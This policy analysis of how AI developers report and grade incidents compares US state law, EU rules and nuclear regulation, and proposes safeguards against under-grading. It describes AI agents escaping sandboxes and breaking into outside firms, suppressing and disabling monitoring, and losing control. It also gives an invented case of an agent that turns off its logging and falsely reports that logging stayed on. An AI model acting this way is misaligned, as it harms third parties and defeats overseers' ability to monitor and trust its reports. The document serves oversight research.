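| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under these laws if they don't. For a company just over that threshold, the largest California fine for one missed report would be about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU maximum would be at least 3%.

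Large developers also have to send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. In California a developer can set a different "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so any promise in the framework about how to respond to a severe grade has legal force. The developer can still change that promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

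### Words that leave the grade to the developer

The state laws' clause on deception is the only one of the four that doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, and it depends the most on the developer's judgement. Staff have to decide whether the model was deceiving them or had made a mistake, whether it was trying to get around monitoring, whether a test had provoked the behaviour, and whether the act demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. If they decide it didn't increase the risk that much, the developer doesn't have to report it under that clause.

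"Materially increased" has no numerical threshold. Suppose staff estimate that the yearly chance of a catastrophe involving their model has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. They could call the increase material because the risk is five times as high, or negligible because it rose by only 4 in 100,000. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC had a numerical guideline, so GAO's consultants could later show that the agency's own estimate exceeded it.

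The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately try to elicit deception from their models, and reporting every instance would be useless. It covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deception. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so a model that deceived its monitors during one would probably fall outside the exception. A developer could still try to avoid a report by describing the test's purpose more broadly.

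California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, while New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. A New York developer will therefore find it harder to gain time by prolonging its analysis, which US nuclear operators can do when findings are ambiguous. The starting point may still be hard to establish. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

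Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This is stricter than the NRC's rule on significant information, which excuses a sincere misjudgement. But the ban covers only statements, so a developer that grades an incident too low and doesn't report it breaks the law only if the incident actually met the reporting threshold.

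Neither state law requires developers to keep a record of incidents they decide not to report. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Three invented incidents

The differences between the laws are easier to see with examples.

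In the first case, an agent doing routine work inside the company turns off logging for its own session because logging slows it down. It finishes the job properly, then writes in its summary that logging stayed on.

In the second, an unreleased model gets out of a sealed hacking test and copies customer records from a real payroll company. It doesn't hide this from its developer. The payroll company spends $200,000 on repairs.

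In the third case, a hospital uses a released agent to tidy its files. The agent also changes a setting in the medication system, against instructions. A patient receives the wrong dose, is ill for two days and recovers.

| Incident | Reportable in California and New York? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden change to logging | Only if it shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk | No |
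| Payroll break-in | No | Disputable, because the model is unreleased |
| Wrong dose | Only if this was a "loss of control" | Only if the illness was "serious harm" |

The logging case meets most of the conditions in the deception clause, since the agent misled its developer about monitoring and nobody was testing for such deception. The developer would probably argue that a routine coding job can't have raised the risk of a catastrophe. An outsider could answer that the clause is meant for models that will hide from their monitors. Under EU law, the incident isn't reportable because it harmed nobody.

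In the payroll company case, the state laws more clearly require no report, but that result is harder to defend. The model took customer records, not model weights, and it injured nobody and deceived nobody at the developer. The damage would have to be 5,000 times greater to reach $1 billion. The EU's Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the leak might also breach the EU's data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before release, except testing in real-world conditions. A sealed test that leaks doesn't fit either description well, so a developer could argue that it owed the EU no report.

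Whether the state laws require the developer to report the hospital case depends on "loss of control", which neither law defines. The developer could argue that staff never lost control of the agent because they could switch it off at any time. European officials would instead have to decide whether two days of illness is "serious". If the patient had died, the EU's Code would have required the developer to report the incident within ten days, but reporting under the state laws would still have depended on the meaning of "loss of control".

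### What the states have learned so far

The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. The office's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, isn't due until January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether any developer has reported an incident, or how often developers have done so.

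California Attorney General Rob Bonta has obtained some information by other means. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of deceiving and endangering the public and calls it a "public nuisance" (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

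*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a complaint alleging that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, the company reportedly sent public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

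Neither Boone nor Smalley mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53. Such a claim would be awkward for the Hugging Face incident after Snow's statement in August. It remains possible for the other incidents because the suit also alleges unlawful business practices, and in California such an allegation can rest on a breach of another statute.

One episode that Bonta cites closely resembles the first invented incident. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53's reporting requirement would depend on whether the agents had deceived anyone and how much they had raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge both.

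According to Goryachev, who writes about AI on a personal website, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, citing the Hugging Face incident. Goryachev says the company argued that public safety needs a firmer basis than developers finding their own problems. This is some evidence that developers don't always want high reporting thresholds, though a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

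### Counting events that hurt nobody

US nuclear operators must report a seriously degraded barrier even if nothing has leaked. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The broad claim that it isn't a cyber threat would rest on narrower ones. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled user without security expertise find and exploit a weakness in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident. If such a user found and exploited a weakness with the model's help, the developer would have 24 hours to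 tell a government agency, even if the user had only attacked their own computer. The agency could then investigate the model and order all the relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

The proposal would replace a judgement about harm with a comparison between an event and a claim written in advance. The developer would still write the claim, and almost no event would contradict one as vague as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", so the agency would have to insist on specific claims. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, which would exclude the unreleased model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

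A different approach is to list some events that always require escalation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control would each lead to immediate escalation without proof of harm. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

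Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 because theft of model weights counts only if it causes death, injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting requirements don't mention property damage, so the criticism applies even more strongly to them.

### Adding up small incidents

Another of their criteria is to grade incidents together when they share a root cause and occur within a set period. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to do this with computer failures. SB 53 has no such provision.

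Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten real incidents. Five qualified for escalation and two for a lesser alert, while three required no response. One of the five was the mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the researchers rated the whole pattern 4 or 5. They did so even though they found that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Rating the images as a group helped, but someone still had to judge that the total was worse than those descriptions implied.

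OpenAI now attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models resorting to forbidden methods on hard tasks. If most of the roughly 80 losses of control at OpenAI had the same cause, an assessor would group them and grade them as one large problem instead of 80 small ones.

Sidhu and colleagues consider how to count incidents an open problem. They ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. The count can determine whether an event is reportable. Suppose a model breaks into 600 companies and does $2 million of damage at each. If the break-ins are one incident, the $1.2 billion total exceeds California's threshold. If they are 600 incidents, each falls far below it.

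They also ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins. They found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

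### Would lower thresholds flood the authorities?

A low threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, as it can at a nuclear regulator. Sidhu and colleagues describe a related problem inside companies, where staff must check large numbers of automated alerts. They expect that as AI systems grow, it will become harder to catch incidents without overloading staff. They propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, which should make reports quicker to compare but wouldn't reduce their number.

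The number of reports would depend on the reporting threshold. A duty to report every sign of internet access would be absurd, since Anthropic's search found such signs in 9.2 million transcripts, but a duty to report every break-in at a real organisation would have produced four reports from the same search. A state office could manage even 80 reports from OpenAI, especially since California's form requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

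Ortega answers the worry about burden by limiting the scheme to frontier models and the most extreme threats to national security. Developers whose models don't pose such threats would have to do little, and the requirements would grow as models became more dangerous.

Gomez and colleagues accept that some harms are so constant that a simple trigger would never switch off, making escalation meaningless. For these they suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer that normally sees one moderately serious misaligned act in 20,000 sessions might set a tolerance of one in 10,000. It would then file a single report when the rate passed that level, instead of hundreds of reports on individual acts. But staff could keep the rate below the tolerance by grading more of the moderate acts as low.

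## Whether the nuclear cases predict under-grading by AI developers

TEPCO, FirstEnergy and Chubu Electric all hid or misdescribed something about their plants, and an honest account would have cost each of them money or time. It is tempting to conclude that AI developers will play down their models' misbehaviour in the same way. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. When one party finds a problem, grades it and pays for a severe grade, the grades it reports tend to be lower than the true ones.
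2. In the nuclear cases, this arrangement helped to cause what went wrong. Local culture and bad individuals were not the whole explanation.
3. AI developers are in the same arrangement.

If all three hold, outsiders should expect AI developers to under-grade.

The conclusion needs only premises 1 and 3, but the nuclear cases are evidence for premise 1 only if premise 2 holds. If premise 2 fails, evidence from other industries might still support the argument.

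### When under-grading pays

Suppose a severe grade would oblige a company to take a step that costs C, such as a shutdown or a delayed release. A company that grades honestly pays C. A company that under-grades pays nothing unless somebody exposes it, which happens with probability p. It then has to pay C after all, plus a penalty F. Its expected cost is p(C + F), so under-grading pays when

p(C + F) < C, which is the same as p < C / (C + F).

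If C is $10 million and F is $30 million, the break-even chance of exposure is 10/40, or 25%. At a 20% chance, under-grading costs the company $8 million on average, which is $2 million less than honest grading. At a 30% chance, it costs $12 million, which is $2 million more.

If a rule defines its threshold in ambiguous words, the company can argue that it chose the lower grade in good faith. The penalty might then fall to $5 million, which would raise the break-even chance to 10/15, or 0.67. Reducing the cost of an honest grade has the opposite effect, as the lower row shows.

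| Cost of an honest severe grade | Break-even chance of exposure, $30 million penalty | Break-even chance of exposure, $5 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | 67% |
| $2 million | 6% | 29% |

In February 2026, OpenAI defended itself by calling its own safety framework ambiguous, although the dispute was over what a grade required rather than the grade itself. It had graded a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that grade. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It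 denied breaking the law. It also said it had no definitive test of how independently a model could work, so it had relied on proxies and expert judgement. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower reading when it wrote the rule. But it also interpreted the rule itself, and the stricter reading would have required it to add safeguards.

### What economists say about self-reporting

The calculation is a version of one in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, people who have done something harmful can either confess and receive a guaranteed sanction, r, or keep quiet and risk a larger one, s, with probability p. They confess only if r is no more than p times s. Replacing r with C and s with C + F gives the formula above.

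Kaplow and Shavell also allow for examiners who make mistakes, which matters a great deal for grades based on judgement. If an outsider who examines an under-graded incident accepts the low grade half the time, the expected cost of under-grading halves. With the $30 million penalty, the break-even chance of an examination doubles to 50%. With the $5 million penalty, under-grading costs only $7.5 million on average even if an examination is certain, so it always pays.

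In a fuller version, people can report a lesser act than the one they committed, which is close to under-grading. The authority must decide how often to check each kind of report. Suppose that reporting no incident costs a company nothing, a low grade costs $2 million, a moderate one $5 million and a severe one $10 million, and that the most it can lose for lying is $40 million. A company that calls a severe incident moderate saves $5 million and risks another $35 million, so checking one moderate report in seven is just enough to deter it. The same reasoning gives the rates for the other three kinds of report.

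| What the company reports | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|
| No incident | 25% |
| Low | 21% |
| Moderate | 14% |
| Severe | 0% |

The mildest reports need the most checking because a dishonest company benefits most from them. OpenAI's human reviewers do roughly the reverse when they look at the cases its monitor ranks highest. That makes sense for stopping a dangerous session quickly, but it does little to catch grades that are too low.

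This is a theory of how an authority should design its sanctions, and Kaplow and Shavell did not claim that real sanctions work so well. They thought the discount for reporting oneself was often too small, given how unlikely people who kept quiet were to be punished. They also noted that some people underestimate the penalty, don't realise what they have done, or know that in their circumstances they are unlikely to be caught.

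### How large are the real costs?

OpenAI has described the expense and delays that followed one set of severe findings. After the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar total. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

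Suppose a similar pause would cost a developer $50 million. California's maximum fine for one missed report is $1 million, so a developer that feared only that fine would gain by under-grading unless the chance of exposure exceeded 98%. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, which would lower the break-even chance to 14%. Officials can impose less than the maximum, though, so the real figure for the EU could be a good deal higher.

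Exposure can also cost a company more than the reporting fine. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, state officials listed earlier warning signs and wrote that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. In a later suit, California seeks the profits OpenAI made from the practices the state objects to.

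The simple calculation assumes that an honest company pays only C, but that suit shows it may also face legal costs. OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible, and California sued it anyway. The suit challenges the company's safeguards as well as its statements, so it isn't a punishment for honesty. But other developers' lawyers will have noticed it. If they expect an honest severe grade to bring $10 million in legal costs on top of a $10 million delay, C doubles, and the break-even chance with a $30 million penalty rises from 25% to 40%.

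### What the calculation leaves out

Reputation can encourage or discourage honest grading. A company caught under-grading loses trust, which adds to F, but a company that publishes a severe grade may lose customers, which adds to C. Nuclear operators also share a reputation. Their industry body, INPO, rests on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. That gives each operator a reason to care about the others' honesty, but it may also give all of them a reason to keep bad news within the industry.

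A company can gain from rules that make severe findings expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control systems company. Kimura thought the monitoring OpenAI wanted California to require might be necessary, but that it could also burden smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned the governor that small companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs.

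Conscience matters too, since people often tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. An engineer at Davis-Besse objected twice to inflated inspection figures, and Chubu's staff repeatedly pointed out that the company's documents did not describe its real method. But conscience is a better defence against falsification than against under-grading, because someone who writes down a false measurement knows it is false, while someone who has talked themselves into a "low" grade can feel honest.

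Leaks make p depend on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about an under-graded incident independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one will talk is 18% if ten people know and 45% if thirty do. If the break-even chance is 25%, the secret is worth keeping when ten people know but not when thirty do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an office that investigates tips, and pays or protects the people who send them, could make many other AI rules more effective. In this example, it would do so by raising the 2%. Under-grading is harder to expose this way than a forged record, because many people who know the facts may not realise the grade is wrong.

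A company can also lower p by not investigating, because a developer that never looks into why a model misbehaved has no damaging explanation to disclose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. It cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason AI should be immune.

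Finally, the formula treats a company as one person. The engineer who picks the grade bears neither C nor F, and may care more about angering a manager or missing a launch date. FirstEnergy would probably have been far better off finding the cavity in its reactor head early, but the employees who overstated the inspections were trying to keep the plant running through that winter.

### Do self-assigned grades run low?

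The nuclear scandals are weak evidence for premise 1 because they are all cases that somebody exposed. An operator that grades its cracks fairly for 40 years doesn't make the news, and neither does one that under-grades them without anyone noticing. Three scandals could come from an industry where under-grading is rare or one where it is routine.

A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to giving a rate. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% really were. Even if every plant in that 7% was truly over, auditors passed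 52 of every 59 plants over the limit. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the reports became more truthful and the plants cut their pollution.

This is good evidence that the incentive caused much of the false reporting, because the reports changed when the incentive did. It is less useful for estimating how far off AI developers' grades might be. The auditors were outsiders working for a client, while a developer's staff grade their own employer's product. The auditors also misreported a number that somebody could measure again, which is bolder than choosing the milder of two adjectives, as a developer's staff might.

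Aviation is a partial counterexample. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, notes that EU rules make reporting aviation incidents mandatory but non-punitive, with identifying details removed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise suggests that reporting systems may work better when reporters share an interest in the risk or have legal protection. Both fit the formula, since honest reporters have less to lose under such rules.

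There is no comparable rate for AI. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, examined 18 incidents from that year and borrowed criminologists' term "dark figure", for crimes that never reach the official record. They treat the known cases as an undercount because the company that runs an agent also controls the logs, the labels and the timing of any disclosure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected incidents users had posted on X, concludes that nobody can work out the true rate without developers' internal monitoring data.

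A developer's silence is therefore hard to interpret. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and KQED warned in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that this didn't mean no models had escaped elsewhere. By 8 August, NPR had reported that a Meta model had breached an outside firm during a security test, a story cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

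Lemieux and Abouzeid do cite one count with a denominator: in tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in late July, 10 of 122 runs contained unauthorised actions. But this is a rate of misbehaviour, not of wrong grades. A developer could miss half its incidents and still grade the rest correctly. Premise 1 is therefore plausible as a tendency, especially where an honest report is expensive and outsiders rarely check, but nobody knows how strong the tendency is at AI companies.

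### Was the arrangement to blame at the nuclear plants?

Davis-Besse is an awkward case for premise 2. The NRC's inspectors misread the corrosion just as the plant's staff did, so self-interest can't be the main reason for that mistake. Self-interest explains the letters of autumn 2001 much better, because by then the company was trying to avoid an early shutdown.

TEPCO is also an awkward precedent, because Japan's as-constructed standard gave managers a motive to hide even cracks they had correctly judged harmless. In hiding those cracks, they broke the rules without under-grading anything. A developer under a more sensible rule would have less reason to do the same.

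Hamaoka supports the premise better. The old standard had never covered earthquake assessments, and it had been gone for years by the time Chubu rigged most of its earthquake assessments. The three cases involved three companies in two countries under quite different rules, but in each the company produced the evidence, judged it and stood to lose from an unwelcome result. Neither Japan's rule on cracks nor one company's culture can explain all three.

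But every other operator was in that position too, and in 2002 NISA confirmed falsified records of voluntary inspections only at TEPCO. The arrangement can explain why lying was possible and advantageous, but not why TEPCO lied and the others apparently did not.

Culture and incentives are also hard to separate. Chubu's top managers harshly reprimanded the earthquake team for the slow review. The reprimands were bad management, but they also passed the company's incentive to avoid delay on to the people choosing the seismic waves.

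Another weakness is that the cases mostly involve omission, falsification and the selection of favourable data rather than under-grading. A company willing to forge a date would presumably also choose a generous grade, which is easier and safer, but this is an inference. The most direct candidates for under-grading are the nine findings that TEPCO dismissed as too minor to report, but it published no measurements that would let an outsider regrade them. The cases therefore support only a fairly modest version of premise 2, that the arrangement gave these companies a motive and an opportunity to misreport, and that people used the opportunity at TEPCO, at Hamaoka and in FirstEnergy's letters.

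### How far AI developers are in the same position

AI developers find and grade their own problems and bear the resulting costs, so premise 3 is broadly true. But they differ from nuclear operators in ways that change C, F and p.

Under-grading is more likely because there is no agreed measure of severity. Lemieux and Abouzeid sorted their incidents into 16 groups and rated the evidence for each. For 13 groups, they had high confidence that an AI agent had carried out the act, but they had high confidence about why in only one. The reason matters for the grade, because an agent that misread its instructions is less worrying than one that ignored them. A grader can therefore nearly always find a milder explanation that the evidence doesn't rule out. Anthropic first gave a milder explanation of its summer incidents and later withdrew it, although it never doubted that its models had carried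 out the break-ins.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that AI developers have no equivalent of the full-time inspectors whom the NRC has stationed at every US nuclear plant since 1978. METR's staff come closest, but they work inside the companies by agreement. Resident inspectors don't guarantee that problems are found, however, since the two at Davis-Besse missed the corrosion.

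Competition probably raises C. A utility that shuts a reactor for a month mostly loses that month's electricity sales, while a developer that delays a model for a month may permanently lose customers to a competitor.

Other differences make under-grading less likely. A severe grade for a misaligned act often triggers no obligation, so C may be close to zero, leaving developers little to gain from assigning a lower grade.

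Transcripts also help, because an outsider can regrade a misaligned act from the log years later, while nobody can now measure the cracks in the shrouds TEPCO scrapped. That works only if the developer keeps the log and somebody reads it. When OpenAI rebuilt an internal service after an outage in July, it erased a message board its agents had been using, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. The company later said reviewing its petabytes of agent logs would take months.

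Developers also don't control all of the evidence, just as TEPCO didn't control GE's files. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public website-scanning records to show that AI agents had probed three providers of public data for weaknesses after ordinary requests failed, and it linked two of those cases to OpenAI's agents. But such records cover only what agents do on the open internet, and an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's network may leave no trace anywhere else.

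Developers have also given themselves severe grades. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability. OpenAI could have used this uncertainty as an excuse to wait for firmer evidence, but it delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the grade on 1 September.

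The same post announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, a judgment OpenAI also made itself. After a company gives its model a severe grade, it still decides what that grade requires and whether it has done enough, so the pressure moves to those decisions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this kind of decision.

The argument therefore supports a narrower prediction, that under-grading is most likely for borderline acts inside a developer's own systems, when a severe grade would delay something valuable and the criteria are loose. The missed acts that OpenAI judged "low-severity" before restoring access to its long-running model fit that description. This is a reason to want them regraded, but it doesn't prove the grade was wrong. Under-grading is least likely for conspicuous acts that have already reached somebody else's computers.

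### The wider debate over nuclear analogies

Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology study other questions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that many dealt with the early history of the bomb, rivalry between states, or treaties and international agencies. A smaller, newer group studies domestic safety regulation, including inspections and incident reports. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic that AI rules can build on existing ones.

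Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies dominate AI development, and that experts disagree about the risks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that the possible consequences are comparable, but argues that AI spreads so much more easily that its governance must operate at "software speed". *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the NRC has improved its rules after accidents, while some researchers fear that a first AI catastrophe would leave no second chance. It also mentions the reply that most AI failures today are small and visible enough to learn from, and leaves the question open.

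Hatz points out to critics that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, warn about what doesn't work, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The argument about under-grading is a warning, and most of the objections don't apply to it. Whether AI is software matters a lot to anyone who wants to copy the NRC, but it has little bearing on whether a company will choose the cheaper of two grades.

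Two of the objections do apply, and they make the warning more serious. Fast development leaves outsiders less time to check a grade before the company acts on it. Because experts disagree about the risks, a developer can usually find a respectable one who shares the milder view.

Ortega defends the analogy on the grounds that the worst nuclear and AI accidents would be similar in scale. A 1975 report for the NRC estimated that a worst-case reactor accident would kill 3,000 people soon afterward and up to 60,000 more through cancer, and Ortega argues that future AI systems could also kill thousands of people within months. This scale is a good reason to want incident reports from AI developers, but it doesn't show whether developers would report honestly. Aviation accidents can kill hundreds of people at once, yet the industry has a working system of non-punitive reporting.

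Some of the historians in the review warn that the past offers no counterfactuals and that a single case can mislead. We can't know, for example, what a disinterested engineer counting the nozzles at Davis-Besse in the autumn of 2001 would have reported. Duflo and colleagues could make that sort of comparison because they changed the auditors' incentives for some plants and not for others, so their experiment supports premise 1 better than any of the nuclear cases does. The nuclear cases are more useful for showing where to look, such as in a report that exists in two languages or a calculation that somebody ran 2,000 times.

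## Safeguards for self-assigned grades

Outsiders can make under-grading harder without knowing how often AI developers do it. Nuclear operators and regulators have tried versions of six safeguards, which protect different steps between a finding and its consequences.

| Safeguard | Step it mainly protects | Failure it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Record everything, with a recording threshold far below the action limit | Record | Omission |
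| Keep the triggered obligation in proportion to the finding | Grade and report | Under-grading and omission, by weakening the motive |
| Let someone else set or review the grade | Grade | Under-grading |
| Keep raw records and every changed grade | Record and grade | Falsification and selection of favourable data |
| Protect informants and give them a route past management | Report | Any of these, if somebody inside knows |
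| Require complete and accurate information, with personal liability | Report | Falsification and omission |

### Recording small findings

If staff must record findings far below the action limit, a log entry doesn't commit anyone to an expensive step. An engineer can record a doubtful reading first and decide later what it means.

US nuclear plants work this way, and the NRC has found it worthwhile to check how operators handle the problems they record. King reports that inspectors made 972 findings in ten years under the procedure for these checks, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were white, the lowest colour that brings extra inspection.

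But somebody has to look for patterns in the records. Davis-Besse had plenty of evidence of clogged filters and boric acid in its air coolers, but nobody recognized the pattern. NRC officials told GAO that even if the plant's inspectors had reported more of what they saw, the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs significant.

The NRC later required operators to inspect their reactor heads. One of these inspections found new nozzle cracks at Davis-Besse in 2010, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). Without that inspection, the cracking could have led to a repeat of the 2002 head degradation. In 2026 King nevertheless recommended spending fewer inspection hours on boric acid corrosion, citing survey data and the industry's good performance. But that performance may be partly a result of the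 inspections.

An AI developer could define its recording threshold by the kind of act instead of the harm it caused. The developer would log every case in which a model used a password nobody had given it or tried to switch off monitoring, even if no harm resulted. Software could make most of the entries, but people would need to add to the same log. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

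The main drawback is the number of entries. Anthropic used a classifier to look for mild "biased reasoning" in training, where a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, which would mean 20,000 to 40,000 entries per million episodes. Staff couldn't read them all and could miss the important ones.

The developer could track the rate and read a random sample of entries. If 1% of the entries were serious, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only one in 1,000 were serious, the chance would fall to 26%, so the developer would still need a monitor that ranks entries by severity.

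### Obligations in proportion

Japan's fitness-for-service reform let operators report a harmless crack without having to stop the reactor. The NRC also scales its response to the colour of a finding. A white finding leads to some extra inspection, while a red one puts the plant in the highest category of oversight, with thousands of additional inspection hours, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety* (2016).

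A developer could do something similar for misaligned acts. A "low" grade might require a fix and an entry in the monthly count. A "moderate" one might require staff to rerun the situation with variations and keep the model away from the affected system until they finish. Only a "high" grade would lead to the model's suspension. Honest grading would then have milder consequences in most cases, so a smaller chance of exposure would be enough to deter under-grading.

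However, a badly spaced scale just moves the incentive to under-grade to the boundary where the cost jumps most. Suppose a moderate grade costs a developer $100,000 and a high one costs $20 million. Calling a high-severity act moderate would save the developer $19.9 million, which is a very strong incentive to under-grade. If the developer adds two grades in between, costing $2 million and $8 million, lowering a grade by one level saves at most $12 million.

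If the consequences of a severe grade are too mild, a company may get used to them and be slow to stop when a finding calls for it. The company also can't control every consequence, since an honest grade may still lead to a lawsuit.

### How the NRC sets a colour

Another approach is to take the grading away from the party that a severe grade would hurt. Since 2000 the NRC has done this for problems that come up in its inspections. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the version in force since May, the agency grades an operator's lapse, such as a poor maintenance procedure, by how much danger it caused. A pump failure that involves no such lapse gets no colour grade, although the NRC may deal with it in other ways.

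1. An inspector decides whether the lapse is more than minor. A minor one gets no colour.
2. The inspector works through screening questions, which either make the finding green or send it on for closer study.
3. For findings that involve reactor accidents, a risk analyst usually estimates how much the lapse raised the chance of core damage. A second analyst reviews the estimate.
4. A panel of four managers agrees on a preliminary colour.
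5. The operator can respond in writing or at a meeting, which is normally open to the public.
6. The NRC issues the final colour. It aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

| Colour | Safety significance | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | 1 in 1,000,000 or less |
| White | Low | More than 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | More than 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
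| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The estimate depends on how long the problem lasted. Suppose a broken emergency pump would add 60 in a million to the chance of core damage if it stayed broken all year. If it was broken for 30 days, the added risk is about 5 in a million, which is white. If it was broken for 90 days, the added risk is about 15 in a million, which is yellow. If the operator can show that the pump failed only five days before the repair was complete, the finding is green. The colour may therefore depend on when a part broke, which nobody may know for certain.

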